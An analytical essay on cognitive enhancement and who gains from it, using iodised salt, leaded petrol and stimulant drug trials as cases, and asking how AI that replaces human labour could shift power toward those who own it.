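# Access to cognitive enhancement and the concentration of power through AI

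## What cognitive enhancement is and how it could affect who holds power

Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising a person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide above what it would otherwise be. Examples include schooling, coffee, iodised salt, stimulant drugs, choosing embryos by their genes, brain implants and tutoring by artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in their survey *Cognitive Enhancement*, define the term similarly and include improvements to outside equipment as well as to the brain. They judged that computing had done far more than medicine for people's ability to process information. They estimated that most biomedical methods improved scores on typical test tasks by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Trained memory techniques could improve performance by 1,000 percent or more, but only on narrow memorising tasks.

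Some writers define enhancement more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* covers only biomedical interventions. So does the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Beyond Humanity?*, includes only deliberate interventions that act directly on the body or brain. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish therapy from enhancement but allow that the distinction may have no practical significance, because somebody born with a poor memory could take an enhancing drug and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease. The broad definition is more useful for questions about power, since a salt additive that prevents a deficiency and an implant that adds a new ability can both change what people are able to do. Its drawback is that philosophers developed most of their arguments about enhancement with genes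 and pills in mind, and not all of those arguments apply to software.

Cognitive enhancement could affect who holds power by changing whose work is needed. Governments and companies have needed soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers, and people whose work others need can bargain, refuse or leave. In AI-driven power concentration, a small group gains control over economic, military or political decisions because AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. Enhancement might slow that process by keeping more people useful for longer. It might also speed it up if the people who control the strongest AI are also the first to buy enhancement.

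### Four capability gaps

A capability gap is a difference in what two parties can get done, so the claim that enhancement "widens the gap" is vague unless it specifies the parties. The gap can be between individuals, between countries, between AI developers and the public (a developer can use a model it has not released), or between humans and AI systems.

Cognitive enhancement can reduce some inequalities while increasing others or leaving them in place. For example, an AI tutor might help weak pupils more than strong ones, but only in countries with good internet connections. It would narrow the gap between people in those countries and widen the gap between those countries and the rest. The company that built the tutor might still keep a much stronger model for itself, and even well-taught pupils might leave school to find that AI does the jobs they trained for.

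### The fear of a hereditary elite

The older literature focuses mostly on inequality between people, and on what happens when parents can pass an advantage to their children. In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) expected equality to be the first thing lost to the movement to free humans from their biological limits. Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a belief that all people share a human essence, which outweighs differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. If some people modify that essence, they may claim rights that others lack. People who would rather not modify themselves may find that they have to in order to keep up, and citizens of the poorest countries will probably have no access.

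Fukuyama himself says that equal rights have coexisted with wide natural differences in intelligence, so a pill that adds a few points should not disturb them. For enhancement to threaten those rights, enhanced people would have to differ so much that others doubted whether they were still the same kind of being, and he does not indicate in the essay how large that difference would be.

In *Genetic Enhancement* (2005), the law professor Maxwell Mehlman thinks that even quite modest genetic advantages could undermine a democracy if only the rich could buy them, because they would destroy the belief in equality of opportunity. He worries most about changes to the germ line, which pass to a person's descendants, and he calls the resulting class a "genobility". He accepts that providing enhancement free to everyone would solve the problem, but thinks the cost would be prohibitive.

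Mehlman was answering the philosopher Ronald Lindsay, who preferred to wait and see. Lindsay had argued that many people would want enhancement for its own sake rather than to beat others, that a genetic aristocracy would not seize power overnight, and that nobody could judge what justice required until the technology existed. Mehlman replied that a slow takeover is more dangerous because people may not notice it. He also argued that doing nothing means choosing to let wealth decide who gets enhancements, and that by the time there is enough evidence, only the rich will have them and they will have little reason to share. Both agree that restrictions will find little support before the harm is visible, so Mehlman asks for preparation through legal groundwork, surveillance and early warning signs rather than an immediate ban.

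That seems reasonable, but Mehlman doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be or how long it would stay expensive. An enhancement that was expensive, heritable and powerful would have the effect he fears. If it were cheap or weak, the genobility would look much like the existing upper class, which already gives its children houses, tutors and school places.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have described how the market could produce the split. Human intelligence varies fairly little compared with the gap between humans and the next-closest species. Once people can buy intelligence, it could vary as widely as income. The wealthy would have to keep buying enhancements to avoid being overtaken by other wealthy buyers, while everyone else would rely on technology that had entered the public domain. If innovation sped up, the gap between the best technology and the public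 version would grow. Eventually, the richest might be so far ahead that economists could treat them as a separate species.

The productivity gap between people who buy enhancements and everyone else depends heavily on how long the others have to wait. If the best enhancement on sale raises its users' output by another 5 percent each year, and everyone else gets each version free when its twenty-year patent expires, buyers stay about 2.7 times as productive as the rest (1.05^20). At 20 percent a year, the same delay makes them about 38 times as productive. With a one-year delay, they would be only 1.2 times as productive, even at 20 percent a year.

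Korinek and Stiglitz do not treat the split as inevitable. They compare enhancement to health care, which some countries regard as a right and others ration by ability to pay, and they think countries could differ over enhancement in the same way. The comparison is not very comforting, since by their figures life expectancy is two thirds higher in the richest countries than in the least developed ones.

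In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (2025), Greg Bognar, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues that stories in which genetic enhancement creates an elite are somewhat circular. They assume that only an elite has the technology, without explaining why no government banned it or broadened access. Bognar instead imagines a society where genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and voluntary, and where the state may subsidise them. The society still splits, because many citizens distrust the authorities. The science is hard to follow, regulators and large genomics companies vouch for the products, and many people believe that nature is benign and that altering genes destroys what makes us human. Bognar compares this to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which many people refused even after hundreds of millions had taken them.

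The scenario is speculative, as Bognar says, but the vaccine precedent really happened, and it shows that a low price does not guarantee that a technology will spread through a population. The important factors are how many people use the technology, how soon and how intensively.

### Positional goods and benefits to other people

A positional good is worth having only if others lack it. If two applicants for one place at a law school both take a pill that adds ten marks to their scores, the same applicant gets in as before, and both have paid for the pill. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that if enhancement were purely positional, pursuing it would be a waste, because each person's gain would be someone else's loss and people would spend heavily just to keep up.

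They deny that most cognitive abilities are like that. A good memory is useful whether or not other people have one too. People who think better may also solve problems for everybody, including those who never took the enhancement. According to a review of his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan conjectures that many biomedical enhancements will have network effects, becoming more valuable to each user as more people have them. Literacy works this way, since writing is of little use to someone whose neighbours cannot read. In an interview with RealClearMarkets, *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), Buchanan presents literacy and numeracy as earlier products of the same human drive to improve our capacities. Because enhancements can make people more productive, he expects governments to take an interest in spreading them, as they do with education.

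The claim about spillovers is plausible, but the spillovers are hard to measure. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point goes with 2.1 percent more income for men and 3.6 percent more for women. Some of that income may reflect extra output, which benefits others, but some may come from beating a rival to a better-paid job, which adds nothing overall. The income figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

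Literacy shows that an enhancement can reach almost everyone in a country, but much of its spread came from compulsory schooling, so the example supports Buchanan's hopes for government better than it supports any belief that enhancements spread by themselves. Bostrom and Sandberg make no such forecast. They argue that whether enhancement adds to inequality depends on whether it is expensive like good schools or cheap like caffeine, how much training people need to use it, and what regulators do. They see reason for optimism in the possibility, tentatively supported by drug studies, that it is easier to improve people at the low end of the range than people whose brains already work near their biological best. They also note that requiring patients to find a willing doctor favours the well connected.

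A society that depends on literacy also shuts out people who cannot read. Bostrom and Sandberg expect other enhancements to create similar pressure. If passengers prefer airlines whose pilots take alertness drugs, a pilot who declines them may lose work, even though no one forces pilots to take them.

Progress in enhancement can also turn a real benefit into a positional one. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an "enhanced rat race", in which people born a few years later have powers far beyond those of people enhanced earlier. It might then be rational to prefer that nobody had enhancements. Sparrow limits the argument to certain cases, and much depends on whether people can update their enhancements. An adult can install new software but cannot redo an enhancement made at the embryo stage.

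Knowledge can grow for everyone at once, but one faction gains control over a parliament or an army only at the expense of others. An enhancement that made a few people much better at winning power might therefore leave most people with less say, even if it made the whole population richer. Spillovers that answer concerns about welfare would still leave this concern about domination unresolved.

### Slow spread as the injustice

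In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) treat domination as a serious concern but do not conclude that anyone should hold enhancement back. They argue that political inequality can be unjust even where nobody is poor. American women who could not vote before 1920, for example, suffered an injustice whether or not they were well off. An innovation that gave its owners outsized influence over politics would be unjust in the same way.

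The other harm they describe is exclusion. Most people might become "enhanced cooperators", whose enhancements let them work together in new, more complex and very productive ways. Anyone without the enhancements might then be unable to take part in the main forms of economic life, or do so only badly, and would in effect be newly disabled. American law already requires courthouses to install wheelchair ramps as a right, not as charity, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to people without enhancements.

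Domination is the danger while only a few people have the technology, and exclusion is the danger later, when nearly everyone has it but a minority does not. Slow diffusion prolongs both dangers, which is why Buchanan, Cole and Keohane locate the injustice there. They think prohibition is unpromising because nobody can predict well which innovations will do harm, and because research banned in one country tends to move to another. Mehlman also sees problems with bans, despite his fears about enhancement. In *Biomedical Enhancements*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that a "War on Enhancements" would have to intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient and deal with drugs that regulators had already approved for medical purposes.

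Their remedy is a treaty body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. It would offer prizes and grants, but its main tool would be a licensing option. Where a patented product spread too slowly in some country because of a monopoly price, the institute could authorise that country to let other firms make it. Action would come in stages:

- The institute puts the product on a watchlist and tells the producer privately.
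- If diffusion does not improve, a public warning follows, and then a formal proposal with perhaps 45 or 60 days for comment.
- An assembly votes. One version has 32 members: eight industrialised countries, eight developing countries, eight non-governmental organisations and eight innovating firms. Immediate action would take a supermajority overall, plus a majority in three of the four groups.
- The licence runs for a limited time, from one year to about ten, and only in the country concerned. The institute pays the patent holder a "fair price", somewhere between nothing and the full monopoly value.

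Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expect the threat to do most of the work, with firms cutting their prices before anyone has to vote.

The scheme suits an overpriced pill very well. It suits other enhancements less well because a licence removes only the part of the price that comes from the patent. A brain implant also requires a surgeon, and an AI model requires a lot of computing hardware to run. If a company keeps its best model on its own servers, a rival has little to copy even with permission. The procedure would also take at least many months, which is a bigger problem for a technology that goes out of date in that time than for a malaria drug.

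Funding is another weak point. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane reject the philosopher Thomas Pogge's rival plan to reward drug companies from an international fund, partly because rich countries do not keep their funding promises. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set a foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national product, but 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded it. Their own institute would need less money, but its compensation payments would come from the same governments.

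### What changes when AI does the work

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that a society depends on able people. Bognar gives a reason to doubt this in a passing remark that an evil mastermind who wanted an army would find it cheaper, quicker and less risky to build drones than to breed supersoldiers, who need food and schooling and may rebel. The same goes for an ordinary employer choosing between enhanced staff and AI.

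A toy example separates the possibilities. Ana can produce 100 units of work a day and Ben 130. (These are amounts of output and not IQ scores, which have no true zero and so cannot yield meaningful ratios.)

| Change | Ana | Ben | Ben's output divided by Ana's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 30 |
| Ana gains 15 | 115 | 130 | 1.13 | 15 |
| A tool multiplies both by 10 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 | 300 |
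| A tool multiplies Ana by 10 and Ben by 20 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 2.6 | 1,600 |
| AI agents work alone; Ana pays for 50 and Ben for 5 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 45,000 in Ana's favour |

A remedy for a deficiency adds 15 to the lower figure, which narrows the gap by either measure. The tool that multiplies both figures by ten is harder to judge, because Ben's lead grows from 30 to 300 while his share of their joint output stays at 57 percent. If influence depends on shares, as it might when the two bid against each other for the same advertising space, nothing has changed. If Ben needs a fixed sum to do something that Ana cannot stop, such as hiring a private guard, the larger difference matters. The tool that suits Ben better raises his share to 72 percent and widens the gap by either measure. In all of the first four rows, Ben would win a contest for a single job.

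In the last row, each agent produces 1,000 units whoever owns it, so output depends only on how many agents each person can pay for. Ana, the less able of the two, produces ten times as much as Ben, and another 15 points of ability would not increase either person's output.

Much depends on whether the agents work alone. Suppose instead that they need direction, so that a person's output is her ability multiplied by the number of agents she runs. Ana then produces 5,000 units and Ben 650. Raising Ana's ability by 15 now adds 750 units, more than Ben's entire output. So while AI still needs people to direct it, it can make enhancement more valuable than ever, especially to people with many agents. Once AI no longer needs direction, enhancement has no value for work, and what people can do depends on what they own. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They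 find that if machines can fully replace workers and something such as land remains scarce, real wages fall and the owners of the scarce resource collect the gains.

Judging how a particular enhancement could affect who holds power requires answering three questions. The first is how large the gain is and who gets it. A gain that goes mainly to people who start behind narrows the gap between people, while one that multiplies existing advantages widens it. The second is how soon the enhancement reaches most people and at what price, which determines how long a small group can use its lead and whether an institute is needed to speed up access. The third is whether the enhancement keeps people needed once AI is advanced. Even an enhancement that greatly helps those who start behind and soon reaches most people at a low price could leave its users with little to bargain with if nobody depends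 on their work any longer.

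## Iodised salt: a cheap enhancement that reached most people

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that control growth and development. For roughly the first half of pregnancy, a fetus makes little thyroid hormone and depends on its mother's supply. The hormone helps young nerve cells move to the right places in the brain and later grow the insulation that speeds their signals. Too little iodine in the mother disrupts these steps, and giving the child iodine at school age cannot repeat them. Severe deficiency can cause cretinism, which combines profound intellectual disability with stunted growth and often deafness. A child with a milder deficiency may look healthy but learn less well. *U.S. women of reproductive age have borderline mild iodine deficiency* (2026), a factsheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, ranks iodine deficiency as the most preventable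 cause of intellectual disability in the world.

Soil in mountainous regions and flood-prone areas often contains little iodine, so the crops and animals raised there do too. Adding iodine to salt is a convenient way to make up the shortage because nearly everyone eats salt in fairly steady amounts. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends 15 to 40 parts per million of iodine in household salt. At 30 parts per million, 5 grams of salt a day supplies the 150 micrograms of iodine an adult needs.

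### The American evidence

Iodised salt first went on sale in the United States in Michigan in 1924, and the Morton Salt Company began selling it nationwide later that year. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used this sudden change to estimate iodine's effect on intelligence. To estimate how short of iodine each area had been, they used medical examinations from the First World War, which recorded how many recruits had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid that iodine deficiency causes. To compare the ability of each area's young men before and after the change, they used records from the Second World War. The army tested its recruits and sent a larger share of the high scorers to the Army Air Forces, so the proportion of an area's recruits who ended up there is a rough guide to their scores. If iodine raised intelligence, that proportion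 should have risen more in areas with a lot of goitre than in areas where food already contained enough iodine.

Feyrer and colleagues concluded that iodisation raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most deficient quarter of the population. If the other three quarters gained nothing, the average gain across all Americans was nearly 4 points. The estimate is indirect because the records list each man's branch but not his test score, and the conversion into IQ points depends on assumptions about how the army used its test. The recruits were all men.

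Iodisation also killed people. A thyroid that has gone without iodine for decades may contain lumps that overproduce hormone once iodine intake rises, and the excess can fatally strain the heart. Feyrer and colleagues found a large rise in thyroid-related deaths after 1924, mostly among older people in the most deficient areas, and estimated that about 10,000 people had died by the early 1940s. Their brains had long since finished developing, so they bore the risk for the benefit of children, most of whom were not yet born.

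Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2020), in *When It Rains It Pours*, studied those children as adults. They compared people exposed to iodised salt in the womb with slightly older people who were not, in states with high and low iodine deficiency. Iodisation raised income by 11 percent, labour force participation by 0.68 percentage points and full-time work by 0.9 percentage points, and young women accounted for most of the change.

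The two results don't quite match. An 11 percent rise in income corresponds to a gain of 3 to 5 IQ points, rather than 15, on the income estimates that Bostrom and Sandberg cite. Some of the shortfall is expected, because many people got enough iodine even in states where goitre was common. It is harder to explain why women gained most. Perhaps most young men would have had jobs anyway, while a little more ability made a larger difference to whether a woman took one.

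### Estimates from other countries

Most estimates from elsewhere are below 15 points. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, a systematic review, lists three earlier meta-analyses, which put the IQ deficit in iodine-deficient populations at 13.5 points, 8 to 10 points and 8.7 to 12.5 points. Its own estimates for young children run from 6.9 to 10.2 points. The 13.5-point estimate, from 1994, has the weakest support. Only two of its 18 studies were randomised trials, and others compared villages with more and less iodine, which may also have differed in many other ways that affect children's development. The second meta-analysis separated the two kinds of study and found a difference of 8 points where researchers had supplied iodine and 10 where they had only compared communities. Around 8 points seems a reasonable working figure for the gain from correcting a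 serious deficiency.

The third meta-analysis pooled 37 studies of Chinese children. According to a summary in *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine*, children in places with enough iodine scored 12.45 points higher than children in severely deficient places who had received no iodine supplements, but only 4.8 points higher than children in deficient places who had received them before and after birth. Supplements thus seem to have closed about three fifths of the gap.

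A shift of that size has its largest proportional effect at the extremes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and places with enough iodine average 100. In the untreated places, about 12 percent of children would then score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, and about 2 in 1,000 would score above 130. With supplements, about 5 percent would score below 70 and about 10 in 1,000 above 130. So supplements that narrow the gap between regions can also produce several times as many very able people in the poorer one.

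The benefit of correcting mild deficiency is less certain. Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring*, reviewed four trials and four cohort studies and found no significant improvement in children's mental development scores. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy*, an overview of meta-analyses, reports inconclusive results for mildly to moderately deficient women, and one of the main analyses could pool only two trials on child development. By contrast, in a randomised trial of salt rather than tablets, *Pre‐pregnancy iodized salt improved children's cognitive development in randomized trial in Ethiopia*, infants and young children in the communities that received iodised salt scored higher than those in the control communities. Timing may explain part of the difference, because women can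 use iodised salt before conception but usually start taking tablets once they know they are pregnant.

### How long it took to spread

Iodised salt spread quickly in the United States, although the federal government never made it compulsory. By about 1930 Morton sold roughly eight times as much iodised salt as plain, and by the 1950s about three quarters of American households used it.

Most of the world got iodised salt much later than the United States. *Iodine Intake from Universal Salt Iodization Programs and Hashimoto's Thyroiditis* gives worldwide figures of 10 percent of households in 1990 and 66 percent in 2003. About nine in ten households therefore still went without a product that costs almost nothing 66 years after the first American sales. The 1990 figure is uncertain. UNICEF's *Worldwide, 89 per cent of people consume iodized salt* warns that many national estimates from the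 early 1990s were extrapolated from salt production and can't properly be compared with later household surveys. Still, only an enormous error could account for the rise.

The delay had more to do with a lack of government action than with price. *Nearly 19 million newborns risk brain damage every year due iodine deficiency*, from the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition (GAIN), puts the cost at 2 to 5 US cents per child per year and the return at $30 for each dollar spent. The return depends on how much a point of ability is assumed to add to later earnings, and GAIN campaigns for iodisation, but the cost is so low that iodisation would be worthwhile even if the return were much smaller. The compulsory licences that Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose would not have helped, because no patent was keeping the price up. Many countries passed laws on iodisation after world leaders adopted the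 elimination of iodine deficiency as a goal at a 1990 summit for children. Zimmermann and Andersson (2021), in *Global perspectives in endocrinology*, counted 124 countries with compulsory iodisation in 2020 and another 21 whose laws allowed voluntary iodisation.

UNICEF estimates that 89 percent of the world's people used salt with some iodine in 2020, which left nearly a billion who did not. Coverage was 92 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, 90 percent in South Asia and a little over 80 percent in Eastern and Southern Africa, the lowest of the regions with enough data. UNICEF had too few recent surveys to give figures for Europe and Central Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, or North America. It counts salt with any iodine, so the share of people whose salt contains enough must be lower.

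Even a product this cheap reached richer people first. In 49 of the 82 countries with data, coverage was at least 10 percent higher among the richest households than among the poorest, though it was at least twice as high in only six. The differences tend to be smallest in the countries with the highest overall coverage, as one would expect, since coverage near 100 percent leaves few households without iodised salt.

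### The return of deficiency

For the latest worldwide review of iodine levels, WHO experts collected urine surveys made between 2009 and 2024. Schoolchildren had too little iodine in 30 of 73 countries in 2003 but in only 7 of 105 in 2024, according to *Беременные сильнее детей и других взрослых пострадали от недостатка йода* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N+1. Pregnant women fared much worse, with adequate levels in only 26 of 62 countries.

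Iodine matters most during pregnancy, but pregnant women can get too little even where salt is iodised, partly because they need so much. A pregnant woman needs about 200 micrograms a day. At 30 parts per million, she would have to eat nearly 7 grams of salt to get it, more than the 5 grams that WHO advises as a maximum. Surveys of schoolchildren can miss this shortfall. *Iodine status of the population in the WHO European Region*, an abridged translation of a WHO report, notes that European children consume more milk than adults do, and that milk is a major source of iodine in parts of the continent.

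Iodine levels have fallen in some rich countries. American women of reproductive age had less iodine in their urine in 2017–2018 than in 2001–2002, and the CDC now describes them as borderline mildly deficient. *Iodine Content of Commercially Available Iodized Salts in Hungary* uses a 2025 international scorecard to list Finland, Germany, Norway, Sweden and four other European countries as having too little iodine. By contrast, the WHO report shows the number of deficient countries in its European region falling from 23 in 2003 to 2 in 2023. Old surveys may explain some of the disagreement, since many countries have no data from the past ten years. The Iodine Global Network, which promotes and monitors iodisation, told the World Health Assembly that such gaps create a false sense of security.

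The evidence on mild deficiency is weak, so it is unclear how worried to be. The WHO report found that compulsory iodisation gives every group enough iodine, except in a few countries that run their programmes badly, while intake has been falling in some countries that leave it voluntary. Diets have changed, and food manufacturers often use plain salt. American doctors have responded by advising women to take a supplement of 150 micrograms a day during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The advice is sensible, but it requires each woman to know about, buy and remember to take something that used to come with her meals.

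### Lead in petrol

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, a year before iodised salt went on sale there. The lead stopped engines from knocking, but it came out in the exhaust and impaired the mental development of children who breathed or swallowed it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that exposure to lead, chiefly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. They modelled these losses by combining measurements of lead in blood with earlier estimates of the harm done at each level.

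The United States began cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. As with iodised salt, every child in the area benefited, whether or not their parents had heard of the problem. A rich family could move away from a busy road, but it could not buy unleaded air only for itself. The phase-out was slower than salt iodisation, taking decades even though it mainly required people to stop adding lead.

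### Why the gap shrank

A person who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more, and too much can harm the thyroid, so the rich could get iodine first but could not use their money to stay ahead. Because the price was close to zero, their head start depended on how well governments and salt producers organised distribution. Where producers iodised all the salt, poor households got the same protection as rich ones without making any decision. Enhancements that people buy individually, such as stimulant drugs and embryo selection, do not spread this way.

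Iodised salt and unleaded petrol count as enhancements under the broad definition, which includes remedies for deficiencies. One might still object that they only restored people to normal, whereas the worry about a hereditary elite concerns people who go beyond normal. But what counts as normal depends on whom a person is compared with. In 1920 a boy from a Michigan town full of goitre was normal for the town, and no doctor would have diagnosed the IQ points he was missing. The same was true of nearly a whole generation of Americans who grew up breathing lead.

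The objection is still a fair warning about other enhancements. Iodised salt narrowed the gap because iodine stops helping once people have enough of it. An enhancement that kept adding ability for whoever kept paying might widen the gap, and the history of iodine gives no reason to think such a product would spread evenly.

Iodised salt is also a slow way to make people more capable. A child born in 2027 to a mother who has only just started using it will not turn 18 until 2045. By then AI may be able to work without people directing it. If so, an extra 8 IQ points would still help that person understand a contract or an election campaign, but would not help them find work.

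## Stimulant drugs: small gains and uneven access

Stimulants work within hours, whereas iodised salt takes a generation to make adults more capable. Healthy people who want to study or work better most often take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) or modafinil (sold as Provigil). Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day.

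### What the drugs do in the brain

Nerve cells signal by releasing chemicals, which they then take back up. Methylphenidate blocks the reuptake of dopamine, which is important for motivation and reward, and, more weakly, of norepinephrine, which is important for wakefulness. Both chemicals therefore stay active longer. Amphetamine works similarly but also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil's mechanism is less clear, but it weakly blocks dopamine reuptake, and according to *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* it also seems to activate the hypocretin system, which helps keep people awake.

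*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The children who had taken stimulants differed from the others in brain regions involved in wakefulness and reward. Their attention networks showed no significant difference, although the sample was large enough to reveal quite a small one. Researchers had long assumed that stimulants treat ADHD by strengthening these networks. The team found the same main changes in five healthy adults scanned on and off methylphenidate, so the result probably doesn't just reflect which children get prescriptions.

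On this account, a stimulant makes a dull task feel more worthwhile and a tired person more alert, but does not make anyone better at reasoning. It helps a child with ADHD who keeps dropping maths homework for something more fun to get more of it done, but does little for a child who already finishes it. The children's school grades fit this explanation. Stimulant use was associated with better grades among children with ADHD and among those who slept too little. Among children with neither problem, those who took a stimulant reacted about a tenth of a second faster in a memory task but got no better grades. Families and doctors chose who took the drugs, and parents reported the grades, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

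### Trials in healthy adults

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies that compared one of the drugs with a placebo in healthy people who were not short of sleep. The table gives their results in standard deviations (SD). The last column converts the overall gain into the percentile an average person would reach on the drug.

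| Drug | Studies | Overall gain | Where the gains were clearest | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 SD | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back impulses (0.27) | 58th |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 SD | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) | 55th |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | No significant gain | None | About 50th |

A gain of 0.21 SD would be about 3 points on an IQ test. But the studies mostly used short tests of one skill at a time, taken while the drug was active, so the figure is not evidence of a lasting 3-point rise in intelligence. Roberts and colleagues also chose fairly favourable conditions, using the highest dose in each study and the testing time closest to the drug's peak in the blood. However, they left out tired people, who may benefit most. They mention an earlier review in which modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more.

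The result for amphetamine is less settled than the table suggests. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva et al., 2015) pooled amphetamine with methylphenidate across 48 studies and 1,409 people. It found gains of about 0.2 SD in impulse control and short-term recall and 0.45 SD in recall after a delay, but no significant gain in working memory. The pooling makes it hard to tell how much amphetamine contributed. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall alone, which found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and self-control. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

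Most jobs require people to combine several skills, but these tests rarely do. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to real work by using the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and the choice is between one 6-kilogram item worth $66 and two 5-kilogram items worth $50 each. The heavier item is worth more per kilogram, but packing it rules out both of the others, so the total is $66 instead of $100. With ten or twelve items, there are far too many combinations to try one by one, so it helps to search systematically.

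Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, on four visits at least a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule they were taking. They solved about half the problems perfectly, and the drugs made no significant difference to that share, but the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also made them move more items in and out, but on all three drugs each move added less value. Their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly.

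### Whether weaker performers gain more

If stimulants help low performers and do nothing for the best ones, they should narrow the gap between individuals. Kay and colleagues describe earlier experiments that follow an inverted U, in which low performers improve most and high performers stay the same or get worse but believe they have improved.

Bowman and colleagues found that people whose moves added more value than average after a placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, while people who started below average tended to rise above it. This reversal appeared in value per move but not in the number of problems solved. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate also tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. If starting ability determined who benefited, the same people should have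 done well on both. With only 40 participants, some of the reversal may be noise.

The inverted U has broader support, and it fits the idea that the drugs mainly increase motivation and alertness. This does not mean they help everyone with low ability. Somebody who struggles with algebra because they never learned fractions may work on a problem for longer and still get it wrong.

### Who takes stimulants

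Early European surveys suggested that only a small minority used drugs for enhancement. *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest* (Singh, Bard and Jackson, 2014) surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland in 2012 and found that under 10 percent had ever used modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall for enhancement. *Use of Neuroenhancement Drugs* found that about 3 percent of 5,967 young men in Switzerland used drugs for this purpose, even though the survey also counted antidepressants, beta-blockers and drugs for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

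Recent American figures are also low. Patrick, Miech and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report*, found that 3.1 percent of full-time college students aged 19 to 22 had used a prescription stimulant without medical supervision in the past year, compared with 3.2 percent of other high school graduates of that age. If students were taking the drugs mainly to beat each other in exams, the difference would probably be larger. Among adults aged 35 to 50, use rose from 1.9 percent in 2015 to 3.0 percent in 2025. Competition for jobs might explain some of that rise, but so might habits that each generation formed when young.

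In 2025, 3.9 million people aged 12 and over in the United States, or about 1.3 percent, misused prescription stimulants, according to *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) from SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance use and mental health. Between 2021 and 2025, misuse fell among people aged 18 to 25 and was stable overall. The survey also counts people who take stimulants to get high or lose weight, so the number who take them to think better must be smaller.

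Far more people take the drugs on prescription. Kay and colleagues cite figures of 6.1 percent for Americans overall and up to 24.6 percent for boys aged 10 to 19. Among teenagers, medical use for ADHD rose between 2005 and 2023 while non-medical use fell, according to McCabe and colleagues' analysis of 259,623 school pupils, reported in *Current Medical Use of Rx Stimulants for ADHD Up in Teens* (2025).

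Medical use and misuse of stimulants often overlap. In Han and colleagues' survey of 83,762 American adults, reported by HealthDay (2025), a quarter of those using prescription stimulants said they had misused them, and 9 percent had a stimulant use disorder.

### The arms-race argument

Critics of enhancement worry that people will have to take these drugs because their rivals do. When students compete for a positional good such as a scholarship, each does better by taking a stimulant, whatever the others do. If they all take one, nobody gains an advantage and everyone risks insomnia or dependence.

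The argument holds only if the drug improves results enough to matter, but a small gain can be enough in a selective contest. If the 0.21 SD gain from methylphenidate carried over fully to an exam in which the top 10 percent win places, a typical candidate who was the only one to take it would raise her chance of a place from 10 to about 14 percent. An ambitious student might well consider that increase reason enough to take the drug.

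The weak point is the assumption that a drug's effects on one task carry over to another. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants four standard laboratory tests as well as the knapsack problems. Neither participants' scores on those tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their performance on the knapsack problems. According to the inverted U, the candidates with a real chance of placing in the top 10 percent also have the least to gain from the drugs.

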